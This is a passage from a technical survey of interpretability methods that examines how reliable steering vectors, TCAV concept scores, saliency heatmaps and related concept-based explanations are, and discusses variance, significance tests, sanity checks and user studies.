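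Tests of general ability usually find smaller losses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a drop of a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at moderate steering strengths. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites drops of 2 to 4 percent on such tests, along with weaker safety behaviour. It proposes a nonlinear method that adapts to the context. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steered models to stop them from "correcting" the dialect and found changes between −1.5 and +2.5 points on MMLU and a mathematics test. The sampling error was about 3.5 points, so these changes could be noise, and the experiment couldn't have reliably detected a loss of 2 points.

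The choice of examples matters here as it does for images. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered a model to answer mathematics questions in Basque. The model got 32.1 percent right without steering, 36.9 percent with a vector made from question-and-answer pairs, and 27.4 percent with a vector for the same language made from general translated sentences. These percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 84 questions, in which case each vector changed the number of correct answers by four.

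A vector can also work against its purpose on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which steering had a strong effect on some inputs, no effect on others, and the opposite effect on the rest. An average gain like the 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B can therefore hide inputs on which adding the vector makes the model express the concept less.

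## Would a second run of TCAV give the same answer?

Every TCAV run compares the concept images with a new batch of random images, so two runs on the same network, concept and class can disagree. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and could draw contradictory conclusions. A new batch changes the CAV, the concept sensitivity of each image, and the TCAV score. Larger batches stabilize the CAV and the sensitivities, but often not the score.

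### More random images steady the vector

If the concept images stay the same, a mean-difference CAV varies between runs only through the average activation of the N random images. The variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N, so, adding up over all the entries of the vector,

variance of the CAV = (total variance of the random images' activations) / N

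Doubling the number of random images halves the variance.

Wenkmann and Garreau proved the same rate for classifier CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Their theorem keeps the concept images fixed while N grows, and makes four assumptions. The random images' activations must surround the average concept activation, with some beyond it in every direction. The classifier's constant term must fall at a set rate to offset the growing imbalance between the two groups. Extreme activations must be rare. Finally, the CAV must approach some fixed vector, so the theorem assumes convergence and shows only how fast it happens. Under these assumptions, the gap between the CAV and the fixed vector, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution. With one more technical condition, the variance falls as 1/N.

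The gradient in an image's concept sensitivity doesn't depend on the random images, so the variance of the sensitivity also falls as 1/N.

To test this, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 CAVs at each batch size from 10 to 300, repeated the procedure ten times, and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance. They report roughly the same 1/N decline for images, census data, text and image-text models. The constant b is the variance that larger batches don't remove. These are the curves for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50.

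| Type of CAV | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would shrink by a factor of 30. The mean-difference CAV comes fairly close, with a factor of about 21, but the variance of the support vector machine, the original software's default, falls by only 37 percent. Wenkmann and Garreau prove a 1/N result for the support vector machine too, so perhaps 300 images are too few for the theory to apply, or randomness in the software's fitting procedure still makes the vector vary between runs.

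A second researcher would probably also collect new concept images. Schnoor and colleagues give the variance of the mean-difference CAV when both groups of images are random. It is the concept images' variance divided by their number, plus the random images' variance divided by theirs. If both groups have a variance of 1 per image, 50 concept images and 50 random ones give 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 5,000 random images only lowers this to 0.0202, because the 50 concept images still contribute 0.02.

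### Forty votes that flip together

The TCAV score depends on the signs of directional derivatives, and a sign can stay uncertain however small the error in the CAV becomes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV would be (1, 0) with unlimited random images. Using a batch of N random images adds an error with standard deviation 1/√N to each entry. Of 100 class images, 60 have the gradient (1, 0) and 40 have (0, 1).

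The 60 images have a sensitivity close to 1, so it is positive in every run. The other 40 have a true sensitivity of zero, so their measured sensitivity is just the error in the second entry. With 10,000 random images this error is typically about 0.01, but it is still positive in half the runs and negative in the rest. All 40 images share the same CAV, so their measured sensitivities have the same sign in any given run. The TCAV score is therefore 1.0 or 0.6 with equal chance, and its standard deviation is 0.2 however large N is. If the 40 signs were independent, they would mostly cancel out and the standard deviation would be only 0.03.

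Wenkmann and Garreau use such "borderline points" to explain why the variance of the TCAV score levelled off in most of their experiments. They argue for this explanation but do not prove it. The table gives the standard deviation the score would still have with unlimited random images, calculated from the constants in their fitted curves.

| Network and layer | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
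| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, an intermediate layer | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | not given |
| BERT on film reviews, layer 4 | 0.19 | 0.15 | below 0.001 |
| Census network, first layer | 0.27 to 0.28 | not given | 0.14 |

Borderline images probably don't fully explain the remaining variation. In BERT, it almost disappears with mean-difference CAVs, even though the network and the reviews are the same. The support vector machine's CAVs hardly stabilized in this range of N, so we can't expect their scores to stabilize either.

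The apparent levelling off could also be a slow decline. Few images in a real network have a sensitivity of exactly zero. If the 40 images had a true sensitivity of 0.01, they would get the wrong sign in 43 percent of runs with 300 random images, in 16 percent with 10,000 and in 2 percent with 40,000. We can't distinguish this case from a true zero with an experiment that stops at 300.

The problem is worst near the end of a network, where every image has the same gradient, so the sign flips for the whole class at once. Nicolson and colleagues therefore avoid using TCAV on layers that have no nonlinear function after them.

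### Several short runs

Averaging the scores of independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs. In the example, averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.04. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed supply of random images into several batches, running TCAV on each and averaging the scores. For uses that need a stable vector, such as steering a model or removing a bias, they recommend one large batch and the mean-difference CAV, which they cite as about 46 times faster to compute than one from logistic regression.

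Splitting the images makes each CAV noisier, and Schnoor and colleagues point out that this pulls the average score towards 0.5. In the version of the example where the 40 images have a true sensitivity of 0.01, an error-free CAV would score 1.0. One run with 10,000 random images gives 0.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Twenty-five runs with 400 images each give an average of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The second procedure is much more repeatable, but its average is farther from 1.0.

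The expected score therefore depends on the batch size. Even if two labs average enough runs to remove nearly all the noise, they can get different scores for the same network if one uses 50 random images per run and the other uses 500.

### Votes between zero and one

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which keeps a single CAV but replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

vote = Φ(α × S(x))

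S(x) is the image's concept sensitivity, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(3) is 0.999. The class score is the average vote. A very large α reproduces the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero gives every image a vote of about 0.5.

With α fixed at 3, the 60 images in the original example have votes of about 0.999. The votes of the other 40 approach 0.5 as their measured sensitivity shrinks towards zero, so the score approaches 0.8. The score's standard deviation is about 0.05 with 100 random images and 0.005 with 10,000.

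A fixed α depends on the units of the class score, however. If the network's outputs were ten times as large, the same α would give sharper votes. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each image's sensitivity by τ, its standard deviation across redraws of the examples:

vote = Φ(κ × S(x) / τ(x))

For a mean-difference CAV, we can estimate τ by first taking the dot product of the image's gradient with each example's activations. We then compute the variance of these products within each group, divide each variance by the size of its group, add the two results and take the square root.

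They recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, which they call α†, the vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior view about its value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), which they call α*, the expected score equals that of s averaged runs with the same total number of examples. Under their assumptions, its variance is never larger than that of the averaged runs. The score from averaged runs depends partly on how the examples were randomly split into batches, and α* replaces that randomness with its average. For a single image with a true sensitivity of zero, this lowers the variance by about a third.

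Neither of these choices makes the score settle at 0.8 in the example. As N grows, τ shrinks at the same rate as the error in the sensitivity, so their ratio varies as much as before. With α†, the shared vote of the 40 neutral images is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even with a million random images. A correct probability should behave this way when the true value is exactly zero, but it means a second run can give a different score.

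Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and between 40 and 400 examples per CAV. They redrew the examples 250 times in each setting and compared α* with the average of five runs. As predicted, α* gave nearly the same average scores and had the lowest variance, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. Variance fell for every method, including ordinary TCAV, as the number of examples grew, so the levelling off that Wenkmann and Garreau observed doesn't always happen. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts.

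They also compared each method with a CAV built from a large reference set. α† agreed best with a reference that pooled all the birds. When they balanced the reference across species, to make it reflect the attribute more than the species that have it, α* was generally more robust. The errors of some smoothed methods rose slightly with more examples because the CAV was converging to a direction that differed from the balanced one, a systematic error that more data can't remove.

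### One vector or several runs

Wenkmann and Garreau advise running TCAV several times, and Schnoor and colleagues advise training one CAV on all the examples. The table compares the methods on the example with 10,000 random images, for 40 images with a true sensitivity of either zero or 0.01. Each entry gives the average score and its standard deviation.

| Method | True sensitivity 0 | True sensitivity 0.01 |
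| --- | --- | --- |
| One run, yes-or-no votes | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.94 ± 0.15 |
| Average of 25 runs | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| One CAV, α* matched to 25 runs | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| One CAV, α† | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.90 ± 0.09 |

Wenkmann and Garreau want the existing score to be repeatable, and their advice is right for yes-or-no votes. Schnoor and colleagues also care about how far the score is from its target. Their α* improves slightly on averaging and uses one CAV instead of 25, while α† gives up some repeatability for a vote that can be read as a probability. Their guarantee for α* assumes normally distributed errors and a known τ. Researchers who have to estimate τ from 30 concept images may lose some of the advantage, so averaging is still a reasonable choice when the software only offers yes-or-no votes.

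### What passing the test means

Kim and colleagues expected a meaningful concept to have consistent scores across runs, and proposed the t-test against 0.5 to check this. But the test only measures whether the average score differs from 0.5, so a concept can pass even if its scores vary widely between runs. In the example with a true sensitivity of zero, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so 25 refits give t = 0.3/0.04 = 7.5 and 500 refits give about 34. The concept passes in both cases, although any two runs have an even chance of disagreeing by 0.4.

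Because every refit uses the same concept images, even a meaningless concept can pass. Suppose somebody picks 30 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and compares them with 30 new random photographs in each refit. Suppose also that every class image has the same gradient at the chosen layer, so each score is 0 or 1. By chance, the mean of the 30 concept photographs lies somewhat above or below average along that gradient, and it stays there in every refit. If it is one standard error above average, the score will be 1 in 84 percent of the refits.

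If the CAVs are mean differences and the averages are normally distributed, the share of refits with a score of 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 across all possible choices of the 30 photographs. At a threshold of 0.025, the test would then call 57 percent of these meaningless concepts significant after 20 refits and 90 percent after 500. The percentage rises because more refits give a more precise result for the same randomly chosen photographs. Random images average a score of 0.5 only if each refit redraws both groups.

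A concept that has no effect can also pass the test. If every sensitivity is exactly zero, the TCAV score is 0 in every refit. That score never varies and is as far from 0.5 as possible, so the concept would appear to have a strong negative influence. The negative result comes from using "greater than" in the formula instead of "greater than or equal to". Exact zeros do occur, for example when a ReLU blocks every path from the concept's direction to the class score. Schnoor and colleagues avoid the false result by counting an image with a zero gradient as 0.5.

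Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores of 30 concept CAVs with those of CAVs fitted to two random groups, instead of with 0.5. This catches the case of zero sensitivity, because the random CAVs score 0 as well. It doesn't solve the problem of the accidental photographs, since all 30 concept CAVs still use the same concept images.

### Shuffled labels

Experiments suggest that false alarms are common. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on GoogLeNet with concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". TCAV's t-test was significant at every layer they tried, even after correction for multiple tests.

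They propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels that mark which examples show the concept, fits a new vector to the shuffled labels, and computes that vector's score. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the score from the real labels. More shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they don't make a small effect significant, because the test never divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of scores.

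Pfau and colleagues also replaced the concept sensitivity. Their version, RCAV, takes a fixed-length step along the CAV and measures how much the class probability changes. The table gives the share of significant results for textures and sharks, before correction for multiple tests.

| Test | TCAV's sensitivity | RCAV's sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
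| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Pfau and colleagues treat all of these as false positives, but nobody knows whether texture really has no effect on how GoogLeNet classifies sharks, or colour on how it classifies aprons, so some of the 60 percent could be real effects. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure, because the network and the images are the same throughout.

No concept can pass the permutation test in the last layers if every TCAV score there is 0 or 1. Each shuffled score is then exactly as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. RCAV counts an image as positive even if its output doesn't change, so a concept with no effect gets the highest possible score from RCAV and the lowest from TCAV.

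*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) replaces the derivative with a test of whether the network's output is statistically independent of a concept once the other concepts are known. The test accumulates evidence as data arrive. To limit false positives to a chosen rate, here called α, it rejects independence only when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5 percent. Concepts that need less data to reach the threshold rank as more important. But the result depends on which other concepts are on the list. A network that recognises zebras by their manes would still seem to depend on stripes if the list left out manes.

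## What does a direction show that a heatmap does not, and what does it hide?

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with heatmaps on networks that relied on two concepts to a roughly known degree. The heatmaps did badly, but a class-wide score hides things that a heatmap can show.

### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues collected images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. The caption always named the object in one version of the data, while a random word sometimes replaced it in the others. At a noise level of 30 percent, about three in ten cab pictures would carry a word such as "rabbit" instead of "cab". The researchers trained four networks, each with a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both.

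They then tested each network on images without captions. High accuracy meant that the network could recognise the object itself, and low accuracy that it had relied on the caption. For TCAV, they fitted one CAV to each class's images and another to captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled.

The TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, the networks used the object more than the caption at every noise level, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score both rose as the captions became less reliable.

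Accuracy on images without captions is only an approximate standard. It shows whether the network can classify an image from the object alone, but not how much the caption matters when both are present. A network could recognise every cab without a caption and still classify a cab as a zebra when the caption reads "zebra".

Kim and colleagues also recruited 50 people online and showed them two kinds of heatmap from the networks with 0 and 100 percent noise. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's gradient as the image brightens from black to normal, then multiplies the average by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image.

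Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap method, all for the same network. In each task they looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They also rated their own confidence.

People identified the more important concept from the heatmaps 52 percent of the time. This is no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the sampling error with 300 answers is about three percentage points. People were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more than the cab itself in the network trained with reliable captions, but the cab mattered more. Whenever one heatmap method led people to the right concept, the other method did not.

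This experiment is good evidence that people misread these two kinds of heatmap. It doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, because nobody in it saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared people's judgements, made from four images at a time, with a TCAV score computed over a class.

TCAV also received the two candidate concepts in advance, with examples of each. The viewers knew the candidates too, since they had to rate them, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when nobody suspects the captions. A heatmap might do better in that case, because TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought of, while a bright patch along the bottom of several images could draw attention to the captions.

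### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

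Plain gradients and Grad-CAM both changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM weights the activation map of each filter in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the results. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets its negative values to zero at each ReLU, gave nearly the same heatmaps however many layers were random. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed the tests. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

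A bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. If a white digit has pixel values of 1 on a black background of 0, the product is zero in the background and nonzero within the digit even when the gradient is pure noise, so the digit appears whatever the network computes.

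Later researchers agree that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights, but some doubt that the weight-randomization test can rank heatmap methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of random noise do extremely well on this test, since two independent noise maps have nothing in common. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches and found that Guided Backpropagation heatmaps predicted the change in the network's output clearly better than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

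Binder and colleagues add that randomizing only the later layers shouldn't completely change a faithful heatmap. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap before and after the randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questions the original verdict. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well on its tasks, which were designed to remove confounding factors.

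A recent example shows why the results are hard to interpret. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images from its apple classes. The table gives the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
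| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its heatmap comes from low-level image structure rather than from what the classifier learned. But the drop from 0.81 to 0.32 suggests that the heatmap depended on the trained weights of the middle layers. If Binder and colleagues are right, we should expect some similarity while the earlier layers are intact.

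The result also depends on how researchers compare the heatmaps. If three patches have importances of 10, 11 and 12 before randomisation and 12, 11 and 10 after it, their ranking has reversed, but the cosine between the two lists is still 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case. After full randomisation, one type of map had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, but its rank correlation was negative and its most important patches overlapped with the original ones about as much as expected by chance.

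*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Checking whether a heatmap falls on the right object isn't sufficient either because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, people can label where the object is, but not which evidence the network used. If the network recognises boats by the water, a correct heatmap will highlight the water instead of the boat. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warns that common heatmap tools can be unstable and sensitive to how the images were prepared.

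Concept vectors need the same kind of test, since Rahman and colleagues found large TCAV effects even in a network trained on shuffled labels.

### Four ways to score 0.5

A TCAV score does not show which images a concept helps or how large its effects are. The score is the fraction of a class's images with positive concept sensitivity. If a class has four photographs and three have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.75, regardless of which three they are or how large the sensitivities are.

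| Case | Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite effects | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hardly any effect | 0.01, −0.02, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| One large effect | 6, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The first case could occur if half the photographs of cabs showed yellow cabs and half black ones. A step towards yellow might raise the "cab" score for the yellow cabs and lower it for the black ones. Yellow would then affect the "cab" score of every photograph, but its TCAV score would be the same as that of a concept that hardly affected any.

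The fourth way is an average over refits, half of which score 1 and half 0, as can happen near the output.

The usual t-test against 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases. With opposite effects, the score may be 0.5 in every refit, so the concept would fail the test even though it strongly affects every image. A histogram of the individual sensitivities would show the two groups. Averaging the sensitivities instead of their signs wouldn't help, since the opposite effects average to zero.

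A class-wide score is also a poor guide to a particular mistake. If a network labels an ox as a dalmatian, the TCAV score for dalmatians won't reflect that image, because it is computed only from photographs of real dalmatians.

### One vector for each photograph

Net2Vec loses information earlier, when it fits a single vector to all the images of a concept. Mikriukov and colleagues instead fit a separate vector, which they call a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image. Like a Net2Vec vector, a LoCE weights the layer's filters to outline the concept, but it only has to separate, for example, the cars in one photograph from their background. The researchers then look for groups among these vectors.

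Suppose the vectors for nearby cars are all close to (3, −1) and those for distant cars are close to (−1, 3). With equal numbers of each, the average is close to (1, 1), which resembles neither group. A concept whose vectors are all close to (1, 1) would have about the same average.

Mikriukov and colleagues studied six networks on three datasets and found that concepts often split into sub-concepts or overlap. The car concept, for example, split into nearby and distant cars. In an early layer of the object detector DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, which may indicate that the layer doesn't separate these vehicles well. The researchers also looked for outliers, images whose vectors are far from the others for the same concept. A single Net2Vec vector can't show these splits, overlaps or outliers. Fitting Net2Vec to small subsets wouldn't help much, because 50 to 100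 images are enough to average out the smaller sub-concepts.

The separate vectors outlined concepts about as well as Net2Vec and Network Dissection, though the researchers acknowledge that these vectors are somewhat less accurate across the whole dataset. Fitting a vector to one photograph is easier because it doesn't need to exclude the backgrounds of other photographs.

The groups are also harder to interpret because the vectors depend on the background. A car on a road and an identical car on grass need different weights to separate them from their surroundings, so two groups of vectors may reflect two kinds of background. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful for finding biases. But to conclude that a network has two sub-concepts of "car", we would also want to see the groups persist when the same cars appear on new backgrounds. An image with both near and distant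 cars gets only one vector, which mixes the two.

### Locating a concept in one photograph

Several methods combine concept vectors with heatmaps. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a mean-difference CAV and average its weights over all positions, which leaves one weight per filter. At each position in a photograph, the concept map is

M = max(0, p₁F₁ + … + p_KF_K)

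where F₁ is the first filter's activation at that position and p₁ is its weight. With weights of 2 and −1, a position with activations (3, 1) gets a value of 5, while a position with (1, 4) gets 0. The map shows where the layer responds to the concept, whatever class the network predicts.

To estimate the concept's contribution to a class, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels. They keep the positive contributions, give more weight to filters associated with the concept and to positions where the concept map is bright, then sum the results. For the ox mistaken for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. They can average these contributions over many images, but the average can again hide subgroups. Because the method drops negative contributions, it can't show that a concept counted against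 a class.

De Santis and colleagues ran a stricter version of the caption experiment. They used the same three classes, but the tag was a coloured square with a letter, such as "T" for taxis, at a random place in the image. They trained five networks, with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the images. Then they tested each network on images whose tag belonged to a different class from the object.

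Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, and fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis because of the "T". The contributions estimated by Visual-TCAV generally followed these changes. They also showed that the network trained only on tagged images had learned a rule the researchers hadn't built in. It gave almost no weight to the "Z" tag and called any image without a "C" or a "T" a zebra.

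Ordinary TCAV scores were high for both the objects and the tags in all the networks trained with tags, even as accuracy fell. This may not contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because the two experiments measure different things. A network may be sensitive to both the object and the tag, and only their relative strength determines its prediction when they conflict. De Santis and colleagues attribute the high scores to TCAV using only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. If they computed the TCAV scores at the last convolutional layer, as they did the contributions, each run's score may also have been limited to 0 or 1.

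CAVLI, a 2023 method, combines CAVs with LIME. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains, LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, creates many versions with some patches missing, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the patches present. Each patch's coefficient measures its importance. CAVLI also uses a CAV to measure how closely each patch resembles a concept. If the most important patches of a zebra photograph don't resemble stripes, a high TCAV score for stripes is a poor explanation of the network's prediction for that photograph.

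Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from filters instead of labelled examples. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the neurons of the previous layer, then the layer before it, and so on back to the pixels, keeping the total the same at each step. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), CRP lets the score pass only through chosen filters. If a fur filter accounts for 6 points of a "Labrador" score of 10 and an ear filter for the other 4, CRP can show which pixels the ear filter's 4 points came from. Somebody still has to work out what each filter detects, and Net2Vec showed that one filter often doesn't match one concept.

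*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines mean-difference CAVs with LRP and finds the concepts automatically. A language model suggests visible attributes for each class, and a segmentation model locates them in the images. Computing the CAVs from these segments reduces the influence of the background. Multiplying the concept map by the LRP scores then keeps only regions where the concept is both present and relevant to the class.

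Deleting the pixels that ConEx ranked highest lowered a ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet faster than deleting those chosen by eight heatmap methods. The area under the confidence curve was 8.5 for ConEx, 9.5 for the next best method and 12.7 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But ConEx weights each concept by how much the class probability drops when the concept's region is set to zero. The deletion test measures much the same thing, so ConEx has an advantage over methods that don't use this measurement.

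### Tests with people

Few user studies compare the two kinds of explanation directly. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists, notes that evaluations often test only one method. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three heatmap methods in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by people's own ratings, their performance on tasks or automatic measures.

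*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a test of CRP similar to Kim and colleagues' experiment. Non-experts had to decide whether a border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. They did better with CRP and example images for the relevant filters than with any of four heatmap methods, but they rated the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest explanations.

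The largest recent study is less favourable to concept explanations. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 465 people images along with a network's answers. Most groups also saw explanations. The participants then predicted the network's answers for new images without any explanations. The table gives their accuracy relative to people who never saw explanations. ACE clusters image segments by their activations and scores the clusters with TCAV, while CRAFT finds concepts by factorising activations.

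| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

ACE and CRAFT helped people about as much as the heatmap did, and little or no more than giving no explanation. Geng and colleagues' own method helped in the first two tasks. It picks the few neurons that are enough to reproduce the network's answer, uses heatmaps to propose an image region for each, and accepts a region only if blurring it switches the neuron off. This check may be why the method worked better, but the methods differ in too many ways to be sure. The heatmap was included only as a control and was of a type that Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013, so the study doesn't show how newer heatmaps would compare. People without explanations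 were already right about 89 percent of the time on otters and beavers, which left little room for improvement.

Concept explanations can also be hard to read. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, including Ruth Fong of Net2Vec, gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Sixteen were confused by the static concept version, a bar chart that crossed out concepts absent from the photograph. Six participants understood it better after changing a feature of the bird, such as its colour, and watching the bars change. Participants preferred versions where pointing linked the pixels to the names of body parts. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study tested how people read them, not whether they were true of a network.

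Showing where a concept appears in an image helps only if people agree with the location. *LLEXICORP* (2025) tested explanations that describe a concept and highlight it in the image, and participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61 percent of the time. When they agreed with both the areas and the description, they found the explanation useful 89 percent of the time.

Studies with doctors are small and their results conflict. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* compares three studies of radiologists reading prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly on trust and usefulness. In another, also with ten radiologists, heatmaps didn't improve detection of lesions. In the third, seven radiologists who used concept explanations reported better understanding and trust, and scored the scans more accurately.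 But those explanations were also interactive, so the improvement may not have come from the use of concepts.

The review also cites a study in which five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to gradient-based ones. If this is the study by Storås and colleagues, that summary is too simple. Three of the five doctors had a positive impression of Grad-CAM, three of TCAV and two of CRP. Several found CRP's heatmaps too detailed for clinical use. When asked for a favourite, one doctor chose Grad-CAM, one chose Grad-CAM or CRP depending on the purpose, and one wanted all three together. Another preferred a display of typical cases and their concepts, and the last wanted no explanations at all.

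## Does a layer have one correct set of meaningful directions?

TCAV, Net2Vec and SVCCA each describe a layer by certain directions. We can write a layer's activations in infinitely many bases without changing the network's output, so a method needs some further criterion to choose among them, and different criteria lead to different directions. This makes the methods' results harder to interpret than if every layer had one correct set of directions and each method were a way of finding it.

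### Rewriting a layer without changing the output

Let a be a layer's activations for one image and W the next layer's weights. For any invertible matrix B,

W a = (W B⁻¹)(B a)

Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix B and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the weighted sums unchanged. In the toy layer, striped image A has activations (3, 1). The zebra score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, so it equals 2. If B replaces the two neurons with their sum and their difference, the activations become (4, 2), the next layer's weights change from (1, −1) to (0, 1), and the score is still 2. Both versions of the network give the same answer for every image, so a researcher who considers only the activations and the weighted sums that the next layer takes of them has no grounds for preferring one basis.

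A function like ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, breaks this symmetry. Suppose the weighted sums that go into the toy layer's two neurons are 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Their sum and difference are 2 and 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and converting (2, 4) back gives (3, −1). So applying ReLU to the sum and difference instead would change what the network computes. Only a few changes remain harmless, namely reordering the neurons, or multiplying a neuron's inputs by a positive number and dividing the weights applied to its output by the same number.

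This makes the neuron axes special in how the layer produces its activations, but doesn't give them a meaning. The toy layer's activations could all have come out of a ReLU, and the stripes would still lie along (1, 1). The next layer can still undo any change of basis made after the ReLU.

Even a well-chosen direction can have different effects at different strengths, because later layers are nonlinear. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off. For example, suppose the next layer outputs ReLU(neuron 1 − 2) and ReLU(neuron 2). It turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and (3, 3) into (1, 3), so two inputs that lie in the same direction produce outputs that lie in different directions.

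### What SVCCA leaves open

Raghu and colleagues state that SVCCA gives the neuron axes no special status. It selects directions by their correlation with another layer, so the set of directions is unique only if the correlations differ from one another.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the first layer's top two canonical directions, scaled to a variance of 1, and let y₁ and y₂ be their partners in the second layer. Now mix both pairs by the same angle θ:

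u = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂
v = cos θ · y₁ + sin θ · y₂

Since x₁ is uncorrelated with y₂, and x₂ with y₁, the correlation between u and v is

ρ₁ cos² θ + ρ₂ sin² θ

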